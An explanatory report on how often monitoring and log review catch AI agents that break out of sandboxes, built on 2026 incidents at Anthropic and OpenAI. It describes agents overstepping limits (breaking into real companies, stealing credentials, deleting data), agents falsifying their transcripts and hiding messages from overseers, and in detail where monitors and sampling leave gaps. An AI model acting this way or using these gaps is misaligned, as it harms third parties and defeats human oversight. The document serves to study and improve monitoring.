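# How often log review and monitoring catch AI agents that break containment

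## What counts as a containment failure, and what it means to catch one

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files or fetching web pages. It works step by step until it finishes its task or runs out of time. Developers usually confine agents to a sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), an article from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a sandbox as an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Agents sometimes escape through flaws in the sandbox. Nobody can watch thousands of agents at work, so the people who run them rely on logs, reviewed by programs and staff, to learn of escapes.

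A run is one agent's work on one task, from start to finish. During a run, the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. A tool call is a request in a fixed format, such as to run a command or open a page, that the surrounding software carries out before returning the result to the model as text. The transcript is the log of the run, with the instructions at the top. The chain of thought is the reasoning the model writes before it acts or answers. Reviewers rely heavily on it, although Anthropic cautions that models do not always put into words everything that drives their actions.

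A monitor is a program, often itself a language model, that reads transcripts or system logs and flags suspicious actions or runs. A flag that is sent to a person is called an alert. Live monitors check an action before or as it happens and can block it, while offline monitors read the transcript afterwards, too late to block anything.

### Three ways past the boundary

A containment failure occurs when an agent reaches systems, networks or data that its sandbox or instructions should have kept it from. This definition covers three different kinds of event.

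An agent may break out of a sealed sandbox by defeating a barrier that was otherwise working. OpenAI's models did this in July 2026 on their way into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) reports that they exploited a vulnerability in the one internal service through which the sandbox could fetch software. In a milder case in April, testers told Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape, and it succeeded. The researcher in charge found out from an unexpected email, according to *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (Tech Newsday, 2026).

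An agent may also get out without defeating any barrier, through an opening that somebody left by mistake. The operators think the environment is closed, and may have told the agent so, but the network lets traffic through. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* compares this to an old problem in computer security, in which a firewall rule blocks one path but an overlooked connection provides another.

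In the third kind of failure, the sandbox works as designed, but the agent uses access it was deliberately given to exceed its permitted scope. Anthropic had earlier seen Mythos Preview use low-level access to running processes to search for users' credentials. This kind of failure is probably the hardest of the three to find in a log. A connection to an outside address stands out in a network record whatever the agent was trying to do, but a permitted command used for a forbidden purpose looks ordinary until someone compares it with the agent's task.

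Some real cases are hard to classify. Miner gives a separate heading to findings by the security firm Pillar Security, in which a coding agent stays inside its sandbox but writes a file that a trusted program outside later runs. The agent's command then runs outside the sandbox, even though the agent never broke out. It seems best to count this as an opening left by mistake, though the agent's own transcript would show only that it saved a file.

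Attempts are also hard to classify. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them, as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports. The agent reached nothing, so this was not a containment failure in the sense used here. A reviewer would still want to see it, and it would be wrong to count a monitor's flag as a false alarm.

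Such choices can greatly change the reported failure rate. Siren, an evaluation built by O'Rahilly and Kaviani, gives agents routine tasks in sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the newest Claude models looked outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32% of Siren's scenarios, and misused what they found there in 0.6 to 1.6%. Counting every step outside therefore gives a failure rate more than ten times that from counting only misuse. The definition above includes any agent that gets outside, whether or not it then does damage.

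Containment failure is also a narrower term than "loss of control", which press reports often use for the same events. According to the Hindustan Times, a United Nations scientific panel uses "loss of control" for a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. An agent can be outside its sandbox for a day even though humans could stop it if they knew.

### Anthropic's four incidents

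The best-documented examples of an opening left by mistake come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the company's later assessment, which added a fourth incident. In each of the seven runs involved, Anthropic gave a Claude model a hacking exercise against a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside evaluation partner had left it connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. The package ran on 15 outside machines in under an hour, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one and took credentials and user data. In at least one of those runs, it also deleted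 a user's account. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped after identifying the company as real in its reasoning. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried and failed to abort an exercise that had become impossible, then gained administrator access to a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

Anthropic has changed its view of what caused these incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure in the model's own conduct. After more analysis, it concluded that the models' reasoning had also been biased towards carrying on, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. It is also debatable whether the models disobeyed anyone, because the prompts set no limits on where to look for the answer. These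 questions matter less for counting containment failures, since nobody disputes that the models reached systems the sandbox should have kept them out of.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company runs 10,000 agents on 10,000 tasks, 20 of the runs include a containment failure, and one monitor reads every transcript.

| | Monitor flags the run | Monitor does not flag it | Total |
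|---|---|---|---|
| Containment failure | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless run | 100 | 9,880 | 9,980 |
| Total | 116 | 9,884 | 10,000 |

The **detection rate**, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of real failures that the monitor catches, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The **miss rate** is the remainder, 20%. The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless runs that the monitor flags, 100 out of 9,980, or about 1%. **Precision** is the share of flags that are right, 16 out of 116, or about 14%. **Prevalence** is the share of all runs that contain a failure, 0.2%.

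The company can calculate the precision by reading the 116 flagged runs, which is a few days' work. To calculate the detection rate, it would also have to find the four missed failures among the 9,884 unflagged runs, and finding missed failures is most of the difficulty in measuring detection.

How often agents break containment is also poorly known, and it varies enormously with the kind of run. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 evaluation runs, about one in 23,500. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026), a short news item, reports a UK AI Security Institute study in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Both figures come from tests, so neither is a good estimate of the rate among agents doing ordinary office work.

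### The unit and the deadline

A detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it counts. The four Opus 4.7 runs all hit the same company, so a reviewer who found only one of them would have a detection rate of 25% by run and 100% by incident. If a reviewer found one run per incident across Anthropic's whole set, the rate would be four out of seven by run and four out of four by incident. Public tallies can be coarser still. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), a single entry in its AI incident monitor, covers three separate break-ins.

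The figures differ even more when counted by action. Anthropic replayed the first three incidents through auto mode, a live monitor from its coding product that checks each proposed action before it runs. Auto mode would have denied 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, 55% in the Opus 4.7 transcript Anthropic studied, and 7% in the internal research model's transcript. The simple average of these rates is 43%, while Anthropic's own score, counted by incident, is two out of three.

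Scoring a monitor by run or incident requires a rule for turning flags on individual actions into a verdict on the whole, and the rule can matter as much as the monitor. For the cyber classifiers on Anthropic's released models, which are live monitors that look for hacking, a single flagged turn is enough to end the session. Anthropic's offline monitor flagged around 1% of the roughly 1,880 actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, which would be about 19 flags. Anthropic counts that incident as one it would probably have missed, but a one-flag rule would count it as caught.

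Under a one-flag rule, however, longer harmless runs are more likely to be flagged. If a monitor wrongly flags each harmless action with probability f, and its errors are independent, then a harmless run of n actions collects at least one flag with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand, that probability is about 85% for a run of 1,880 actions, so a monitor that is rarely wrong about single actions can still be almost useless for telling harmful long runs from harmless ones.

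Whether a failure counts as caught also depends on the deadline. A catch may mean that someone stopped the agent before it did harm, found the failure within days, or found it at all. By the strictest standard, Anthropic caught none of its four incidents. It identified the earliest, from January 2026, in August, and found at least one other, from April, on 24 July while reviewing old transcripts. It therefore caught at most two of the four within thirty days. With no time limit it caught all four, but that figure is uninformative because an incident is listed only if someone finds it.

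The deadline for catching a failure should depend on what the catch is meant to achieve. Each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone who read the transcript even some hours late might have cut the attack short. A review six months later can't do that, but it is still useful because it can lead to the victims being warned. The two organisations that Anthropic was able to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions themselves.

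### Five stages between an action and a catch

The table above assumed that the monitor reads everything and that a flag amounts to a catch. Neither holds in practice. First the system has to record the action. A monitor or a person then has to read the record, and the reading has to produce a flag. Someone who receives the alert must recognise it as a real failure and not one more false alarm, and somebody must then act on it, by stopping the run, closing the opening or telling the people affected. Written as probabilities for a single containment failure:

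P(caught) = P(recorded) × P(read, if recorded) × P(flagged, if read) × P(recognised by a person, if flagged) × P(acted on, if recognised)

As an illustration, with invented values, suppose that the system records 98% of failures, that a monitor reads a quarter of the records, and that it flags 80% of the failures it reads. Suppose also that staff recognise 70% of the failures behind those flags and act on 90% of the ones they recognise. Then

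0.98 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.12.

Of 1,000 containment failures, the system records 980. The monitor reads 245 of these and flags 196. Staff recognise about 137 of those as failures, and about 123 lead to any action. The monitor's developers could truthfully report a detection rate of 80%, even though the whole system catches only 12% of failures. A perfect monitor would raise that total only to 15%. Having the current monitor read half the records instead of a quarter would raise it to 25%.

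The product of the first two factors is close to what engineers call coverage, the share of agent activity that the system records and a monitor or person reads. The two are equal only if failures are as likely as other activity to be recorded and read. The product is higher than coverage if the operator reads the riskiest runs first, and lower if its agents can act through channels it does not log.

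The multiplication is exact as long as each factor is conditional on the stages before it. In practice people will fill in the formula with rates from separate tests, which can make the result wrong. The failures that reach a person are the ones a monitor found suspicious, and these may be easier to recognise than average, so the result could be too low. It could be too high if the alert includes the model's chain of thought and the model has argued persuasively that nothing is wrong. When a live monitor blocks an action by itself, the last two factors don't apply to stopping that action, but someone still has to notice the block for the opening to be closed.

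People can also learn of a failure outside this chain. A victim may complain, or an agent may email its supervisor. PyPI's automatic defences removed the Mythos 5 package within the hour, but the removal didn't alert anyone at Anthropic that a model was on the open internet. A transcript of the run already existed, and Anthropic says that monitoring the evaluation logs in real time, or reviewing them more thoroughly, would have helped expose the problem sooner. The chain therefore failed at its second factor, reading the logs.

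## Which actions are recorded, and which records are read

An agent's actions can leave traces in four kinds of record: the transcript, network logs, host logs, and the identity and API logs of the services it uses. A failure that is obvious in one may not appear in another, so the chance of having a usable record depends on which ones the operator keeps.

### What each kind of record can show

The transcript is the best guide to what an agent was trying to do, but it covers only the exchanges between the model and its tools. If an agent starts a program that keeps running on its own, or launches a second agent, what that program or second agent does may be recorded in another log or not at all.

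A transcript also contains the model's own account of events, which may be wrong. Mythos 5 recognised that publishing its malicious package would be a real attack if its environment was real, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. A letter to Anthropic from a US congressional office cites this reasoning and presses the company for evidence other than transcripts (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

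Network logs list which machines connected to which addresses, and when. They don't depend on anything the model writes, and the operator can collect them outside the sandbox. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a security tool at OpenAI alerted staff to a port sweep, a search across many machines for one that will accept a connection. But network logs are less useful when forbidden traffic takes a permitted route. The agents reached the internet through flaws in Artifactory, the internal server that OpenAI's sandboxes fetched software from. In a log of the sandbox's own connections, much of this would have looked like an agent contacting Artifactory, which was permitted.

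Host logs and application records cover what happens on a machine, such as programs starting, files changing and new accounts appearing. When OpenAI's staff examined Artifactory on 5 July, they found an unauthorised user account and add-ons that could run commands, which was clear evidence of a break-in. Evidence can also be somewhere nobody thinks to look. Agents in separate sandboxes had been leaving messages for one another in Artifactory, at first in files and later in folder names. After the attack, OpenAI invited in METR, an organisation that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on a dump of more than 70,000 messages and files from the July message board, so the server had evidently been storing the agents' conversations during the attack.

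Identity and API logs record which account made each request, but they may not show which agent was responsible if many agents share an account. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same Artifactory credential, so an entry under that credential could have come from any of them. Stolen credentials cause a similar problem. The agents used login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and a log of those requests would presumably point to the users rather than the agents.

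Records also have to be kept long enough for somebody to read them. A security blog's commentary on Anthropic's latest periodic Risk Report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the company is moving towards keeping customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models. Anthropic currently has an arrangement with some customers to keep none of their data. It wants the change because a hacking campaign can consist of requests that each look harmless, and it has caught several attacks only by looking across many requests. Thirty days would help with that, but it is short compared with the time taken to discover some containment failures. One of Anthropic's incidents, from April, went undetected for roughly three months, according to the Office of Rep. Casar.

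### Records that agents falsify

During the Hugging Face incident, agents extensively researched how to falsify, edit or delete their own transcripts. According to METR, they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read the transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had successfully falsified passages, all on a small scale. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, so if it evaluated them all, about 90 were affected.

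In these passages, the transcript showed one command when a different one had run. This can happen without anyone changing a stored log. The logging software can accurately record what the agent requested and what came back, yet still produce a false account of what happened on the machine. A company could therefore truthfully say that no agent had altered its logs, and METR could still be right that some transcripts were partly false.

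METR explains that falsifying future log entries could make a faked success look genuine, but it could not remove evidence of what an agent had already done. To remove that evidence, the agent would have had to find and change the old entries.

The 7% figure should not be applied to agents in general, because METR's transcripts came from agents that had used the message board, many of which were working together to fool a scorer. But the figure also leaves out any falsification that fooled METR, which had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

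The obvious defence is to compare the transcript with a log that the agent can't influence. A log stored on the host may not be safe from the agent. On 9 July, one of OpenAI's agents gained root access (full control) on the virtual machine that contained its sandbox, and could probably have changed any log stored there. Logs copied immediately to a separate system are safer, as are network logs collected beyond the agent's reach.

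### Activity with no log

An agent doesn't need to falsify its transcript if nobody keeps one. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a case in which an Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company did not log, gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to launch more agents with their permission checks turned off. Nobody was monitoring these agents either. One of them deleted a large number of jobs running on the cluster, and people found out from the damage.

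Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but says it can't confirm this without a monitoring record. The missing jobs made it clear that something had gone wrong, but not why. If the agent had only copied files, there might have been no visible effect.

In another case, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic handled conversations with about 50,000 feedback contractors without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes this as the most serious disclosure in the August Risk Report. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging of their flags, so conversations that should have raised an alert never reached a reviewer.

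The transcripts survived, however. Anthropic later ran another model over them, which flagged 62 that did not come from authorised testing, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in those. The transcripts recorded people talking to a model, not agents escaping from a sandbox. But the case shows that losing the flags is much less harmful than losing the transcripts, because a company that has the transcripts can rerun the monitor a year later.

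### How much Anthropic reads

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also gives the most detailed public figures on how much a developer reads of its agents' activity. A blog post by thezvi (2026), *Anthropic Risk Report*, shortens the relevant passage but gives the same rates. The figures describe the arrangements up to mid-July, before Anthropic found its containment failures.

Anthropic runs two offline monitors, both Claude models, over the activity of most internal users. One reads only the monitored model's output, including its chain of thought. The other also reads the prompt, which is everything the model received before producing that output.

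| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Output with a chain of thought, from the most common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other output with a chain of thought and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have an important effect, from the most common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
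| All traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

The second monitor also reads everything that the first one flags. Other software then removes common false positives and summarises the rest, and staff review about 50 runs a week by hand. At that rate, reading the 141,006 evaluation runs that Anthropic searched in July would take about 54 years. Staff check the monitors' most worrying findings and are very unlikely to see anything the monitors didn't read or didn't flag.

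The monitor in the first row of the table receives only the command an agent asked to run and the reasoning behind it, so its coverage is less complete than it looks. Without the user's instructions or the command's result, except where the model mentions them, it is poorly suited to catching an agent that uses a permitted command for a forbidden purpose. The monitor that can compare the command with the task reads only a quarter of the important calls from common coding agents, and a far smaller share of everything else.

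Cost is probably part of the reason some records go unread. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of API credits to investigate the Hugging Face incident, or about $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts. Routine monitoring would be much cheaper, because those transcripts were extremely long and the total includes METR's experiments and its analysis of the message board. But a company running many thousands of agents has to pay to monitor all of them, and nearly all of their runs will be harmless.

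Anthropic excluded certain kinds of non-coding work from offline monitoring, though it logged most of that work. thezvi also reads the rules as exempting any step in which the model doesn't call a tool, on the theory that such a step can't do harm, and objects that a model could use those steps to plan or to persuade its user.

### What sampling does to the odds

Suppose a run contains k tool calls, any one of which would expose the agent if a monitor read it, and the monitor reads each call independently with probability s. The probability that it reads at least one of these k calls is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. With ten such calls, a 25% sampling rate gives a probability of 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%, and a 0.2% rate gives about 2%.

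| Share of calls read | 1 incriminating call | 10 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |

Reading a quarter of calls is therefore nearly as good as reading all of them when a failure takes many steps, but much worse when it takes only one. If the monitor reads 0.2% of calls, an agent would need to make about 350 incriminating calls before the monitor has an even chance of reading at least one. The monitor would still have to recognise that call as incriminating.

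The result is quite different if the operator samples whole runs. A monitor that reads every call in a quarter of runs reads about as much as before, but it has a 25% chance of reading the incriminating calls, whether there are ten or a hundred. It also sees each sampled run in order, so it may notice harm spread over steps that look innocent one at a time. Whole-run sampling also does better when several runs fail in the same way. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, and a monitor reading a quarter of runs would have had a 68% chance of reading at least one of them.

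A monitor that reads prompts can see much of what came before by sampling one late call. A language model has no memory between calls, so the surrounding software normally sends it the transcript so far each time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that roughly half of the text from agent software reached the second monitor at some point, although that monitor's highest sampling rate was 25%. The repeated transcripts probably explain the difference.

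The Mythos 5 run that put a malicious package on PyPI shows how much it could matter whether a monitor sees the run's history along with each action. The run contained about 1,880 actions, of which Anthropic's monitor later flagged about 19. If a monitor had read a random 0.2% of the actions, each on its own, it would have had only a 4% chance of reading one of those 19. But it would have had a 98% chance of reading at least one action from the run, and if that action had come with the run's full history, the monitor might have seen a good part of the attack. In very long runs it might see less, because the software often has to shorten older parts of the history to make room.

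This arithmetic assumes random selection, but Anthropic's rules are partly fixed. They depend on which software the agent uses and whether a call looks as if it might do something important. Reading the riskier calls first should catch more than spreading the same effort evenly. However, s is zero for any kind of activity the rules exclude, so making more incriminating calls of that kind doesn't raise the chance of detection. Anthropic admits that a model that understood its situation well enough could in principle predict some of the gaps. thezvi proposes giving every output, however harmless it looks, a small random chance of being read. A 0.02% chance would catch few single failures, but no activity would be completely exempt from review.

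In February and March, a METR researcher spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring from the inside by acting as a misbehaving model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concludes that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they rely on written reasoning for difficult tasks. This argument is persuasive where a monitor reads the reasoning, but it is much less reassuring about employees whose agents nobody logs, or about traffic sampled at 0.2%.

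### Evaluations, and plans to read more

The containment failures of 2026 came largely from a kind of activity that developers were not reviewing closely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) concedes that the company's work on containing and monitoring its internal agents missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts, after the fact.

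According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the cyber incidents that led the company to raise its rating of misalignment risk all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. If so, an average sampling rate would have been seriously misleading. Someone who knew only that half of all text from agent software reached the fuller monitor might have thought these failures had a good chance of reaching it too, but the rate for their traffic was hundreds of times lower.

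OpenAI had a similar gap. The models that attacked Hugging Face were running without the automatic review systems that the company uses in its products. Evaluators have a reason to remove safeguards that block a model's actions, because they want to measure what it can do without them, but they can still monitor those actions. An offline monitor does not affect the score, and a live monitor need not affect it either if it intervenes only when the agent leaves the exercise.

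Anthropic now uses a live monitor of roughly this kind in its internal cyber evaluations. When an agent aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company has put a similar monitor into higher-risk training environments. It has also asked every partner that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to track the model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously, using a monitor that has been given the scope of the exercise. The network records might reveal a breakout even when the model's reasoning does not.

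Coverage of everyday work has also grown. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent. By the end of August, Anthropic had expanded offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its most advanced agents. It did not give a percentage, so it is unclear how far the sampling rates in the table still apply. Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which might have prevented the job deletions.

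Anthropic's longer-term goal, which it calls "eyes on everything", is to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI analyse them. This would raise the first two factors in the chain and cover people as well as agents. thezvi judges that Anthropic is not close to completing the set of safety goals that includes this one. OpenAI's plan of action after the Hugging Face incident includes greater use of chain-of-thought monitoring.

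Outsiders have little to compare these plans with. For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May, METR had unusual access to internal models and private information at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that the monitoring systems in use had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that companies publish the fraction of model outputs they monitor for each type of deployment. That breakdown would have revealed the low monitoring rate on evaluations, which an overall average would have hidden. As far as GovAI was aware, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about their offline monitoring.

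## What automated monitors catch

Reading more transcripts helps only if the monitor detects the containment failures in them. That depends on which parts of the record it receives and what its developers told it to look for. A failure it flags can still be missed, because other software discards many flags before a person sees them. Developers have published few figures on any of this. The most detailed come from Anthropic, which ran the transcripts of three of its own incidents back through its monitors.

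### An offline monitor in two stages

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, describes an early version of the company's offline monitor in enough detail to trace how it processes a transcript.

The first stage was another Claude model, Opus 4.5, instructed to look for misaligned actions, meaning ones that go against the developers' intent. It checked a sample of the commands and file edits that Claude Code produced for employees. It also received the earlier actions from each run, so it could judge each command or edit in context. This stage raised about 10,000 flags a week, far more than anyone could read.

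A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then discarded flags that matched common types of false alarm. Another tool summarised the remaining transcripts in pieces, then summarised those summaries. A researcher read the results and about 20 full transcripts a week. Anthropic has since moved to newer models and reads more transcripts by hand, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the same basic order of monitor, filter and human reader.

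The filter makes the flags manageable, but it can discard real failures and can't recover any that the first stage missed. If the first stage flags a share r₁ of the failures it reads, and the filter keeps a share r₂ of those, the two together detect r₁ × r₂ of the failures. With a first stage at 91% and a filter that keeps 80% (an invented figure), they detect about 73%. The summaries can hide more failures, because a researcher has little reason to open a transcript if its summary repeats the agent's innocent explanation.

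Anthropic tested the first stage on four sets of runs that contained attacks:

| Test runs | Number of runs | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle attacks in artificial transcripts | 187 | 91% |
| Simple attacks from the UK AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% |
| Attacks from scholars working with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation | 46 | 98% |
| Real transcripts that staff edited to include an attack | 5 | 100% |

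These are good results, but they cover only r₁. Anthropic did not evaluate the filter, so the detection rate of the whole pipeline was unknown even on the test runs. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) has a similar gap. Three days after publishing it, the company corrected it to clarify that testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system.

The smaller sets also leave a lot of room for error. At 95% confidence, a monitor that caught 37 out of 37 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 8%, and one that caught five out of five could have a true miss rate of up to about 45%. Much of the test material came from old models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, produced the institute's attacks, and a more capable agent might hide an attack better. The runs also contained sabotage, which the monitor was looking for. An agent that breaks containment because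 it is too eager to finish its task may look quite different in a transcript.

Outside reviewers have had little chance to check such figures. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August claims in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

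### Monitors that judge an action before it runs

A live monitor has less information, because it must decide before the action has produced a result. Claude Code's live monitor is called auto mode. When the agent proposes a tool call, the call runs unchecked if a rule explicitly allows it. Otherwise a classifier compares the call with a set of blocking rules and denies it if one applies. The agent sees the denial and the reason, and can try something else. After three denials in a row, the software asks the user whether to approve the action.

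OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called auto-review. A second model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions and either blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them.

| Monitor | What it checks | What follows a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fuller offline monitor | Prompt and output, including the chain of thought | Filter, summary and perhaps a human reader |
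| Anthropic's auto mode | Proposed actions that no rule already allows | Denial, after which the agent carries on |
| Anthropic's live monitor for cyber evaluations | Attempts to probe or escape the test environment | Blocked action, end of the task, alert to a person |
| Anthropic's cyber classifiers | Text going into and coming out of the model | End of the session |
| OpenAI's auto-review | Tool calls that need elevated permissions | Blocked action or a question to the user |
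| OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring | Reasoning, tool calls and sequences of activity | Notice to staff |

Auto mode and auto-review both leave some calls unchecked, and an agent can do a lot with those calls. When OpenAI's agents first built their message board in May, they used credentials the company had given them and did not need to exploit any flaw. A reviewer that examines only calls needing elevated permissions might never have seen those messages.

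If a flag stops only one action instead of the whole run, the agent can learn something about what the monitor blocks from the denial and the reason given, and adjust its next attempt. This is a particular worry during training, when a model might learn to phrase its actions so that they pass the monitor. Anthropic says it modified the live monitor in its training environments to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

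### Anthropic's replay of three incidents

For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic tested its monitors on the Mythos 5 run, one of the four Opus 4.7 runs, and the internal research model's run. It left out the fourth incident, which it had found only recently.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, on actions alone | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns |
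| Auto mode | 66% of actions | 55% of actions | 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor, with chain of thought | About 1% of actions | About 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged, no rate given |
| Offline monitor, without chain of thought | About 50% of actions | No result given | Not flagged |

The cyber classifiers came from three released models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 (Mythos 5 with broader safeguards), and its successor, Fable 5.1. Each classifier would have ended all three sessions almost immediately, within the first 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic scored the models' actions without the instructions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, many of them before the model had reached the public internet.

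Those early flags make the result less impressive than it sounds, because the classifiers look for hacking and hacking was the assigned task. They would presumably have ended a run just as quickly if the agent had stayed within the exercise, so on cyber evaluations their detection rate is near 100%, but their false positive rate may not be much lower. Anthropic switches them off in these evaluations because they flag so much. The replay is good evidence that an ordinary customer would struggle to carry out such an attack with a released model, but the classifiers are almost no help in spotting an agent that has left the bounds of a hacking exercise.

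Auto mode did better at telling the two apart. Anthropic judges that auto mode would have stopped the harm in two of the three incidents. To see what the models would have done next, Anthropic restarted them from points where auto mode denied an action. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company and went back to looking around. Mythos 5 often tried to get past the denial with a similar action, and auto mode denied that too. The workarounds Anthropic saw were fairly simple, but it ran only a limited number of these experiments and does not know how often Mythos 5 would eventually have succeeded.

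Auto mode's one failure was with the internal research model, where it denied only 7% of actions. The model rarely continued its attack after a denial, so one early denial might have been enough. But if the denials had fallen at random, the model would have had about an even chance of completing nine or ten actions before the first one. Anthropic suspects that the run looked too much like a normal hacking exercise, which auto mode is instructed not to block. Without such an instruction, auto mode would probably flag these exercises as indiscriminately as the cyber classifiers do, but the instruction requires it to judge where an exercise ends, which the models themselves had got wrong.

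The software calls the user after three denials in a row, which makes the gap between the incidents much wider. If each denial were independent of the last, this would take an average of about 7 actions at a 66% denial rate, 11 at 55%, and 3,100 at 7%. Real denials probably come in clusters, which would bring the last figure down. The rule also works only if a user is there to answer. Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to complete one of these attacks without its user knowing, which seems right for someone sitting at a keyboard but less so for an evaluation that runs for 10 to 34 hours.

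The offline monitor in the replay was a later version of the two-stage design, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the first stage. Anthropic designed it mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but it should also catch unusually reckless behaviour. It would have caught the Opus 4.7 incident comfortably. It would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the most serious of the three, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the share of actions it flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

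With the internal research model, the chain of thought had the opposite effect. The monitor would have caught this incident, but probably only because the model noticed the harm it had caused and described it. When the monitor saw only the user's messages, tool calls and results, it flagged nothing. Anthropic thinks it may be hard to tell from these alone that any harm occurred.

That catch may have involved some luck. Anthropic restarted the internal model from the point where it had recognised that its target was a real company and backed off. The model backed off again in only about 5.5% of attempts. If the other attempts also lacked a clear admission of harm, the monitor would have had little to flag in them.

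The early version of Opus 4.6 might also have been hard for a monitor to catch. In 87% of its reasoning passages, it described its attacks as being on systems that belonged to the exercise, and it never questioned whether it had permission. A monitor looking for an admission would have found only three remarks, all in one part of the transcript, that raised the possibility that a machine was unrelated to the exercise.

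Auto mode and the offline monitor each caught two of the three incidents. They missed different ones, so together they would have caught all three, which is a decent argument for running both. But three incidents are too few to estimate either detection rate well, since two out of three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. Anthropic also reports that its new live monitor for escapes catches these behaviours "reliably", though it gives no rate and developed the monitor after the incidents came to light. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can try their own monitors on that run.

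### From flagged actions to caught runs

A monitor that flags some actions in a long run may still miss the incident. If a monitor flags each harmful action with a probability of 1%, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one action out of 100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Over the roughly 1,880 actions of the Mythos 5 run, the same formula gives near certainty. The actual monitor flagged about 19 of them, but Anthropic expects that it would have missed the incident.

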